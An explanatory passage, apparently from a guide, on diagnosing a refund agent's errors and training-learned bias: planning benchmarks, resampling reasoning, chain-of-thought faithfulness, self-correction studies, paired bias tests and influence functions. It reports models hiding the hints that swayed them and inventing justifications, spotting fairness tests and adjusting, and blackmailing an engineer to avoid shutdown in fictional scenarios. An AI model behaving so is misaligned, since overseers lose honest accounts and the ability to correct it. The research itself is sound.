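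*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models plan, separately from how well they execute, on 4,209 cases. In some cases the model wrote a complete plan before acting. In others it received a partly finished run and chose the next one to three actions. An AI judge decided whether each plan was correct and which of six errors it contained: a misunderstood goal, an incomplete plan, a broken constraint, faulty logic, misuse of a tool, or an invented fact.

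| Model | Complete plan correct | Next actions correct | Complete plans that broke a constraint | Complete plans with faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 16.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 24.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 43.7% | 36.4% |

Newer models have since replaced all four, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that these rates go out of date quickly. The most common type of error may change more slowly. For all four models, it was breaking a constraint in a complete plan, so an investigator with a faulty plan could start by listing the constraints it had to meet.

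A wrong plan can have a cause outside the model. When Sun, Wang and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Its score for choosing next actions fell less, from 85.3% to 78.7%. If the refund agent started planning badly in the week the shop connected ten more tools, removing those tools is worth trying first.

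Models often plan as if nothing were missing when they lack necessary information, so a confident plan is not evidence that the agent had what it needed. GPT-5 refused 80% of the impossible tasks whose constraints contradicted each other, but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%, respectively.

### Four tests

**Recomputing the result with ordinary code** is the cheapest test, and it supplies the right answer for the others. With a delay of d days and a price P, the shop's rule is

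refund = ⌊d / 7⌋ × 10% × P

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 15 days and €240, this gives €48. If the program, fed with the values the agent used, also gives €24, the agent's arithmetic was sound and one of the values or the rule was wrong. If it gives €48, the error arose between the inputs and the payment. The shop can run the same program on every past claim to find out how many other customers it underpaid. Code can't recompute a judgement, such as whether a claim is doubtful.

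**Repeating the decision** shows whether an error is occasional or consistent. The investigator runs the agent perhaps 20 times with identical context, model version and settings. If it pays €24 in 19 of the 20 attempts, something in the model or the context is causing the error, and the shop can look for it. If it pays €24 only once, the original payment was probably due to chance, and rewording the instructions may achieve little.

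A run of correct answers doesn't prove that an agent is reliable. An agent that errs 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 attempts in a row right, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. With a 14% error rate, a shop with 1,000 claims a month would pay 140 wrong amounts. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the best arrangement met 796 requirements in all three runs and another 526 in only one, so a single attempt can easily be misleading about what an agent can do.

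**Giving the model the verified facts in a fresh prompt** tests the reasoning without the rest of the run. The prompt says only that a €240 order arrived 15 days late and that the shop pays 10% for each full week. This resembles the test for a misreading, in which the agent gets the verified policy passage, but here there is no passage left to interpret. The two tests are more informative together:

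| With the policy passage | With the bare facts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The agent misreads the passage |
| Wrong | Wrong | The agent can't do this reasoning reliably |
| Right | Right | Something else in the original context interfered |

When both give €48, the interference may have come from a long message history, a distracting tool or an earlier statement by the agent. The fresh prompt can't show which of these mattered.

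**Resampling the reasoning from a chosen sentence** can show whether that sentence affected the model's conclusion. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut a piece of written reasoning just before one sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then repeat this with the sentence left in. If the final answers differ between the two sets, the sentence influenced the conclusion.

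Some continuations simply restate the removed sentence in other words and reveal nothing about its effect. The researchers therefore keep only those in which the replacement sentence Tᵢ differs in meaning from the original Sᵢ. (They compare the two with an embedding model and require their similarity to be below the median.) The importance of the sentence is

importance(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

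Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers with the sentence, and p(A′) is the distribution without it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p(A′) × log(p(A′) / p(A)) over all the answers. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

Suppose the suspect sentence is "15 days is one full week". When the reasoning includes this sentence, the agent pays €24 in 90 of 100 continuations and €48 in the other 10. When a different sentence replaces it, the agent pays €24 in 10 and €48 in 90. The sentence's importance is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76. A polite remark about the customer's patience would score close to zero.

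In one of the researchers' examples, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the right answer is 19. From the sixth sentence to the twelfth, the continuations became steadily less likely to reach that answer. In the thirteenth sentence the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct answer jumped. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence would have hidden this jump, because the decision only helps once the model has done the conversion.

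In the traces examined, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. An investigator who checks only the arithmetic could therefore miss the sentence that determined which arithmetic was done. The main results come from 20 traces of one fairly small model working on ten mathematics problems, so they may not hold for a refund agent.

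The method also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and testing every sentence in a trace of that length would take over 14,000 continuations, so it makes sense to test only a few suspect sentences. The model must be able to continue from a half-finished piece of reasoning. Some commercial models don't allow this, so the investigator can restart them only from the beginning of a step.

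A sentence with a low score may still have influenced the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, found that reasoning models often regenerate a removed idea later in the trace. If the agent drops "one full week" but writes "just over a week, so 10%" two sentences later, the answer stays at €24 and the first sentence seems to have had no effect. The paper therefore also measures the effect of keeping the idea out of the entire trace.

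### What written reasoning can prove

Resampling shows which sentences matter, but investigators more often just read the agent's reasoning and believe it. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and call it faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether the reasoning given by its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by DeepSeek R1 disclosed what had influenced their answers. The researchers put a hint into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or a line of data containing the answer. When the hint had influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so an explanation that looks thorough may still omit what influenced the answer.

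In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a justification for the wrong answer. Similarly, if a customer wrote "I think I'm owed €24", a refund agent could adopt that figure and then produce a calculation that arrives at it.

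*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's explanation acknowledged the hint between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. Models acknowledged hints in which a user suggested an answer in 53.9% of cases, and hints that appealed to consistency in 35.5%.

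These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but the improvement may come partly from how the explanations were scored. Two scoring methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines this problem. A percentage of this kind depends on the model, the set of hints and the scorer, so it doesn't measure the chance that a particular refund agent's explanation is true.

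Models can also work out part of an answer without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler text, which contains no reasoning, before they answered. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 45.8% to 57.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, although it needed a different procedure that may have skewed the result. GPT-5.2 gained only three points. A figure, correct or wrong, can therefore appear in a trace with no visible derivation.

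*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) reports evidence that unfaithful reasoning persists in the most advanced public models, though developers' internal evaluations show faithfulness improving in more powerful ones.

The text is still worth reading. Anthropic's questions were easy enough to answer without any written reasoning, and the company notes that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid writing down what it relies on. The resampling results also show that the text can affect the answer, since replacing certain sentences changed it. How much to trust the text depends partly on the task. An agent can easily divide 15 by seven without writing anything down, but it would probably have to write out most of the work of reconciling 40 deliveries with different dates and rates.

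The reasoning text is also better evidence of what influenced the agent than of what didn't. If it says "the customer asked for €24, so I'll pay that", the request probably influenced the decision, but the request may have had an influence even if the text never mentions it. Either way, an investigator can use the text to choose a sentence to resample or a fact to change, and the result of that test is stronger evidence than the text itself.

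An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even weaker evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to pick out the answer a 17-year-old had written, and later to explain their mistakes. The models attributed them to the text or the set-up in only four of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was especially self-critical and used some form of "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. The study concludes that such accounts are better understood as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a readout of how the model decided. So an investigator learns nothing about the count from the refund agent's apology for rushing it.

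### Why agents overlook their own errors

Asking the agent to check its work within the same conversation is also unreliable. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and told the model to look for errors. In other versions, they presented the same claim, character for character, as a user message, a calculator's response or an entry in the agent's memory. An AI judge recorded whether the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

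| Model and task | Flagged in its own reasoning | Flagged in the best other position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% (user) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 86.7% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% (user or memory) |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% (user or memory) |

The increase was statistically significant in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. It was not significant for gpt-oss-20B, a model trained to reason at length. In a smaller check, DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, flagged every error regardless of where it appeared. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the gain doesn't come just from drawing attention to the error. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain mistakes didn't help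 much either.

Each combination had only 30 tasks, and the researchers had selected tasks on which the model failed to correct the error unprompted. The final answers also hardly changed. Models often worked out the right result silently but did not correct the wrong claim. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar blind spot of 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, again with planted errors. For the models' own errors, it could show only that they had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

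An investigator can still use this effect by opening a new conversation and presenting "15 days is one full week" as somebody else's statement, instead of asking the agent to review its own reasoning. If the model rejects the statement at once, it had the knowledge to avoid the error. This suggests that a more capable model would be an unnecessary expense, though it doesn't explain why the error occurred.

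These results differ from those of the experiments in which agents accepted false data from tools, probably because a model can check 5 × 16 by itself but has no way to recompute a delivery date. Instructions can also affect whether a model checks a claim. When Chen, Su and colleagues told a model to treat its memory as true and not verify it, the share of planted memory claims it adopted rose from 3.3% to 70%. A shop that tells its agent to trust the order notes may be preventing a check that the agent would otherwise make.

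### Repairs

The most dependable repairs put the check outside the model. For the refund, the model should supply the dates, the price and the applicable rule, and ordinary code should calculate the amount. The payment tool can then reject any other amount, which also catches the error when the agent calculates €48 in its reasoning but enters €24. If amounts above €40 need approval, the payment tool should enforce that too, because the agent may not apply the rule. To prevent the agent from stopping early, the harness can keep a list of the customer's requests and keep the case open until all of them are resolved.

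An agent's own tests are a poor substitute. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the software agents' programs passed 93% of the tests the agents had written and 60% of tests adapted from the original projects. Another agent adapted the project tests, which may explain some of the gap, but an agent that overlooks a requirement is also unlikely to write a test for it.

Plans are harder to check with code, but a second model can help. Sun, Wang and colleagues had six open models revise their answers, guided by the list of six planning errors. Reviewing their own complete plans helped all six models, and comments from an outside critic helped each one more. When the models chose their next actions, self-review improved none of them and lowered one model's accuracy from 60.0% to 43.3%. The critic's comments raised that model's accuracy from 60.0% to 68.0%. The researchers attribute the losses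 to over-correction, in which a model abandons a sound decision. The refund agent should therefore have its plan reviewed before it starts, but it probably shouldn't be told to reconsider every step.

Better plans also led to somewhat better results. On 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, one round of criticism raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.56 to 0.63 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.62 to 0.69. The critic was a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. It appears to have had reference information about the tasks that the agents lacked, and that a shop's critic would also lack.

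None of these checks covers the agent's discretion to halve a doubtful claim. When the agent uses that discretion, it can reason soundly and still arrive at a preference it acquired in training.

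## Testing for bias learned in training

If the refund agent halves doubtful claims more often for customers with certain names, the checks of data, documents and reasoning will find nothing wrong. The agent's stated reason for doubting a claim may sound sensible.

### How training can tilt decisions

A model learns little about people and situations that are missing from its training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap at Anthropic. Nearly all the safety training for the company's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, and the models sometimes behaved badly in tests where they worked as agents. Similarly, if a shop trained its agent only on claims from big cities, the agent could wrongly suspect customers on remote islands because their parcels are often late.

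Training data can also record people's unfair decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports from federal data that in 2023, US lenders rejected 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants for one common type of home loan. The disparity persists after accounting for credit score, income, debt and loan size. Training a model to imitate lenders would reward it for reproducing that disparity.

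Sometimes the data are accurate but measure the wrong thing. US health systems used a commercial algorithm (a statistical predictor, not a language model) to choose patients for extra help, ranking them by the predicted cost of their care. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. It estimated that correcting the bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Comparing the predictions with patients' bills might not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm could predict costs well and still misjudge illness. The shop would make the same kind of mistake if it rewarded its agent whenever a refund drew no further complaint,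 because the agent could learn to cut refunds for customers who seldom complain.

Models also pick up associations from ordinary text. The wording of a professional biography can carry information about gender, and *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that this information affects later decisions. A hiring tool can produce unequal outcomes even when it never receives a candidate's sex or race.

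The ratings that developers use to adjust a model can also bias it, as with the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the program that scored Claude's answers during training was poor at assessing how an agent should behave when tempted to do wrong.

### The paired test

If the investigator reruns the halved claim with only the customer's name changed and the agent now pays €48, that isn't yet evidence of bias. The agent might have paid €48 on a second attempt under the original name, and the next claim might change in the other direction. The investigator needs to test many claims to show that the changes mostly favour one group.

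The investigator takes a sample of past claims and makes two versions of each, identical except for the customer's name. The name must change everywhere it appears, including the email address and the order record. The order, the dates, the customer's message, the retrieved policy, the instructions and the model version stay the same. The agent handles each version in a separate conversation, with the payment tool disconnected.

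A test for bias needs more than one name per group, because a name also suggests age and social class. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40 names, five for each gender in each of four racial or ethnic groups.

Changing anything besides the name makes the result harder to interpret. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each. The résumés described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". The models estimated higher salaries for the men. The researchers then repeated the test on 300 résumés, using the same descriptions for men and women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

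Here is an invented result for 1,000 claims, each tested under a name from group A and a name from group B:

| | Paid in full under B | Halved under B |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in full under A | 425 | 75 |
| Halved under A | 25 | 475 |

The agent paid in full 500 times under A and 450 times under B, a gap of five percentage points. Only the pairs with different decisions contribute to it. If b pairs favour A, c pairs favour B and there are n pairs in total,

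gap = 100 × (b − c) / n = 100 × (75 − 25) / 1,000 = 5 points

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain such an imbalance. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use this version:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 49² / 100 ≈ 24

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the name made no difference, so 24 is strong evidence that it does. An investigator who reran only one of the 25 claims that favoured group B would have concluded the opposite.

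### How many claims to test

Suppose first that the investigator compares two separate groups of claims instead of pairs, and wants to tell an approval rate of 50% from one of 45%. Researchers commonly set significance at 5%, which means accepting a false alarm in one test out of 20 when there is no gap. They also commonly ask for 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real gap of the chosen size four times out of five. These standards give the constants 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of decisions needed in each group is

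n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

or about 3,120 decisions in total.

Pairing usually reduces this number, because both versions of a claim share whatever else makes it look doubtful. If d is the gap and D is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × (D − d²) / d²

In the invented example, D is 10%, so detecting a five-point gap takes about 306 pairs, or 612 decisions. If the agent decided the two versions independently, D would be 50% and the investigator would need about 1,560 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of decisions. In practice the two decisions often agree. They differed in only 5.8% of pairs when Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on job applications.

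Detecting a small gap takes far more pairs. With D at 10%, a one-point gap requires about 7,800. A small shop may not have that many past claims, and several versions of the same claim don't count as independent evidence. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job advertisement, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole advertisements.

Some pairs will differ by chance, so it helps to include control pairs in which both names come from the same group. An investigator who tests many attributes also needs a stricter threshold for each, because 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests.

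A finding of no disparity means little unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test by planting disparities of known size in the data. It reliably detected the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

### Audits with conflicting results

Researchers have run many such tests on language models in the past two years, mostly for hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) and *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found models that favour women and minorities. Other audits found the reverse, or no reliable gap.

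| Audit | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Real résumés under different names, with and without details of the employer | With details, interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, each given 24,024 pairs of job applications | 2.12 points in favour of White names in the 2023 model; later models showed no gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points |
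| Arcuschin and colleagues | Seven models deciding on job candidates, loans and university admissions | Gaps of 1.5 to 6 points; all those for gender and race favoured women and minorities |
| Keita and colleagues | Five models estimating salaries from matched résumés | Estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Four small open models; 8,373 real mortgage applications, each placed in a mostly White neighbourhood and in one with a large minority population | Three models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version more often, by up to 20.6 points |
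| Vohra and Ravikiran | 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable gap |

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. They suggest that feedback after the main training first overcorrected the bias in the training text and later became more balanced. This would fit their finding that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women, but they didn't examine how any of the models were trained.

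The bias a test finds also depends on what the model is asked. A model can prefer women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them, so Keita and colleagues' findings don't necessarily contradict the hiring audits. The preference for women also appears outside Western settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found it in five models that assessed Japanese-style résumés for Japanese companies.

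The mortgage result is unusually large, and the study's design may have inflated it. The models received the neighbourhood's minority percentage as an explicit figure but no credit scores, so they had less financial information to outweigh it. The models were also small, and most hadn't been trained on the prompt format used. Real lenders had rejected all the applications in the test.

### Realistic context and hidden reasons

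Karvonen and Marks found that a bias that is missing from a simple test can appear in a realistic one. Four open models showed racial gaps of less than about two points when given a short prompt with an instruction not to discriminate. They then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from two points to 11. Removing the passages about diversity from the culture description made little difference to the leading commercial models.

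Other details changed the result unpredictably. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet showed gaps of six to nine points when they had to answer yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but came back when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. The shop should therefore test its agent with the full instructions, policy pages and tools it uses every day.

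This also weakens the reassurance from Vohra and Ravikiran, who used short prompts and mostly switched off extended reasoning. Their most precise test rules out a hiring penalty as large as the one an earlier study found in charitable aid, but not a penalty of that size in lending or triage rankings. They also found that models can identify obvious tests. When four candidates had identical qualifications but different names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked about the request's purpose, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. If a shop mixes test claims with ordinary ones, the model is less likely to identify the test and adjust its answer.

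Comparing an agent's decisions is a much better test for bias than reading its reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the candidate's race or gender was changed, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that models leave out of their explanations. They had an AI model read 30 sample applications, propose attributes that might affect the decision, and write versions with and without each one. This revealed some attributes that an investigator might not have thought to test, such as a formal tone, which raised two Gemma models' loan approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In a trial with deliberately hidden biases, the method detected 85% of them.

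The shop could use the same method to test whether its agent treats customers as less credible when they write casually or make grammatical mistakes. A difference in treatment isn't necessarily unfair, since some attributes may be legitimate grounds for a decision.

An agent can also approve two groups at the same rate and still treat them differently. In the mortgage audit, Mistral-7B rejected both versions of an application at nearly the same rate. But among applications for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it rejected in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White ones. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason like that. For refunds, the shop should compare how often the agent asks for photographs or other proof, as well as how much it pays.

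### Tracing a gap to training

A gap in the paired test shows that the agent reacts to the name, but it doesn't prove that the agent learned this in training. For example, the shop's policy folder might contain an old staff memo warning about fraud by customers from a certain country. The investigator can replace the memo with neutral text and repeat the test. If the gap disappears, the agent was following the memo, so the fault is upstream.

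Biased scores from another system are harder to detect. Suppose an outside company rates every claim for fraud risk and gives some groups higher scores than they deserve. The paired test copies the same score into both versions of a claim, so the agent may treat them identically while real customers still get unequal refunds. The investigator has to give every claim the same neutral score, rerun a large sample and see whether the difference in refunds between groups shrinks.

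If a gap remains, the next step is to **swap the model** while keeping everything else the same. A large change in the gap suggests the original model was at least partly responsible. Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training can narrow down the source further. Agarwal and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and a version that had received further training on finance. The finance version cited "insufficient cash" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in eight of 15 comparisons, while the general version did so in none. This points to the financial training, although the finance version had a smaller average gap in rejections, 8.8 points against 12.0.

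A bias learned in training doesn't always come from the last stage. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final training, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents. A company that kept no training logs, like the provider in the mislabelled-data scenario, can't make this kind of comparison.

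### Searching the training data

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give this formula for the influence of an example z:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
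- f is the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability that the agent halves a claim.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example.
- ∇ is the gradient, which shows how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes.
- H is the Hessian, which describes how the average loss over all the training data curves around the current parameters, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
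- ᵀ turns the first gradient on its side so that the multiplication yields a single number.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last gradient, ∇L, shows which way the example pushes the parameters, H⁻¹ converts that push into a movement, and ∇f converts the movement into a change in behaviour. For a model with one parameter, where ∇L is −0.4, H is 2 and ∇f is 3, the influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. With 1,000 training examples, adding a second copy of this one would raise f by about 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.0006. To study a bias, an investigator could define f as the log-probability that the model halves one version of a claim minus the log-probability that it halves the other.

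For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute exactly. Grosse and colleagues approximated it for models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one case, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top passages were unrelated texts that shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing".

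A high influence score doesn't prove that the scene about Hal caused the behaviour, even though the explanation is convincing. The formula assumes that training has reached a stable optimum, a point large models rarely reach, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates match real retraining poorly. They also searched only part of the training text and didn't cover the later stage of training on human feedback, where some biases may arise. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so the behaviour may not have a single source.

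In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores by retraining small models. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical feature or fact, confirmed that the new model no longer handled it properly, and checked whether influence scores would have picked out the removed sentences. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but many didn't contain the feature or fact. They also cite earlier work in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring only 30% to 55% of the time.

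Text-matching tools are simpler. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output back to trillions of tokens of training text. It looks for the longest word-for-word matches and ranks the documents that contain them by shared keywords (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026). A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that it affected the decision. Small changes in wording also break matches. In tests on computer code, the tool did poorly on longer passages after researchers renamed the variables.

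The wording of a biased refund decision may be too generic to match to particular training text, since a phrase like "this claim looks doubtful" could come from many sources. Searching the training data for the affected names near words like "fraud" would be more useful, but it could show only that the model had the opportunity to learn the association.

Most of these methods are out of the shop's reach:

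| Method | What it can establish | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | The agent reacts to the attribute | Anyone who can run the agent |
| Swapping the model | The gap depends on the model | Whoever runs the agent's software |
| Comparing training stages | The stage at which the gap appeared | The developer, or others if it releases the earlier versions |
| Influence functions | Which examples probably mattered | Someone with the model's parameters, its training data and a lot of computing power |
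| Text matching | The text was in the training data | Someone with a searchable copy of that data |
| Retraining on changed data | Changing the data changes the decisions | The developer, or a provider that trained the model further |

The computation required is a barrier even for people with access, because influence methods need a gradient for every training example they consider (*Influcoder*, 2026). Outsiders can do the most with fully open models. *Dolma* (2024), for instance, is a public collection of three trillion tokens, and its creators trained an open model on it. With a commercial model, the shop can show that a gap exists and ask the developer to investigate.

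### Evidence from changing the training data

Retraining tests the suspected source directly. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's misbehavior. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, or other parts of its later training might have caused it. The safety training might also have had a gap, so that the model fell back on patterns from its initial training text, which included science fiction about dangerous machines.

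They trained versions of Claude on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved:

| Added training data | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 22% | About 3% |
| Documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, with stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

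The first two rows are averages over three scenarios, and the last row covers only blackmail. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised *users* on ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. The smaller set also improved the model's results in a broader safety assessment.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the gap in safety training was largely responsible, and two further observations support them. Models misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied only to the Claude character. Further training with rewards also reduced the misconduct, which counts against the idea that the rewards had taught it. But training on good examples could reduce misconduct whatever its cause, so the experiments are stronger evidence that training data can change conduct than that the missing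 data caused the misconduct.

They also help to separate a learned disposition from a mistake. In one of the blackmail transcripts, the model wrote that its plan could count as blackmail and went ahead because it put its goal first. It hadn't missed a fact or made a logical error that someone could correct. The most effective training changed the model's behavior in situations very different from the training examples, which correcting isolated errors wouldn't do.

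When an agent handles refunds, an investigator can prove from a single claim that it miscounted the weeks. If the agent has learned to distrust certain names, the pattern shows only across many claims. Giving the agent correct facts doesn't remove the pattern, and the gap between groups changes when the model changes. An agent that makes the same miscount every time has a consistent fault, but it is biased only if it miscounts more for one group than for another.

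### Repairs and their limits

The quickest repair is to take away the agent's discretion. The shop can write a rule that defines a doubtful claim, such as one with no delivery record, and have ordinary code apply it. Alternatively, it can send all doubtful claims to staff. Staff can be biased too, so their decisions need the same comparison between groups.

Hiding the customer's name from the model also helps, if nothing else reveals the same information. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and found that models still favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) studies how other cultural details in anonymised résumés can have a similar effect. An address or a phrase in another language could also bias the decision on a refund claim, so after hiding the names, the shop has to repeat the paired test, varying those details.

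Telling the model to be fair is unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions on the mortgage models:

| Instruction | Average gap, Llama 3.1 8B | Average gap, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Follow fair-lending law | Not reported | 6.8 points |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 points | 3.8 points |

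The instruction to follow the law also led the models to give "other" more often as a reason for rejecting applicants from minority neighbourhoods. The prompt format was unfamiliar to the models, which may have affected these results, but the four anti-bias instructions that Karvonen and Marks tried also failed once the prompts became realistic.

Editing the model's internal signals worked better for them. As a model processes text, it represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers found the direction u in which these lists differ on average between, say, Black and White people, and the midpoint b between the two groups. At every layer, they then replaced v with

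v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

which moves every person to the midpoint in that direction and leaves the rest of v alone. All the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and most fell below one. The cost was between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and the researchers tested it only for Black and White and for male and female candidates.

A developer can also change the training data by adding missing groups, correcting unfair labels or choosing a better target, such as illness instead of cost. Deleting the examples that influence functions select may achieve little. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four open models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in those examples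 changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, and did so more than rewriting the answers in random examples. Influence scores are therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even when they fail to identify the cause.

Retraining can also improve a model's test results without changing the underlying disposition. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios much like their tests, it did better on those tests but not in separate audits. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes four new kinds of misconduct in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The shop should therefore keep some names and types of claim out of any retraining and use them only for testing.

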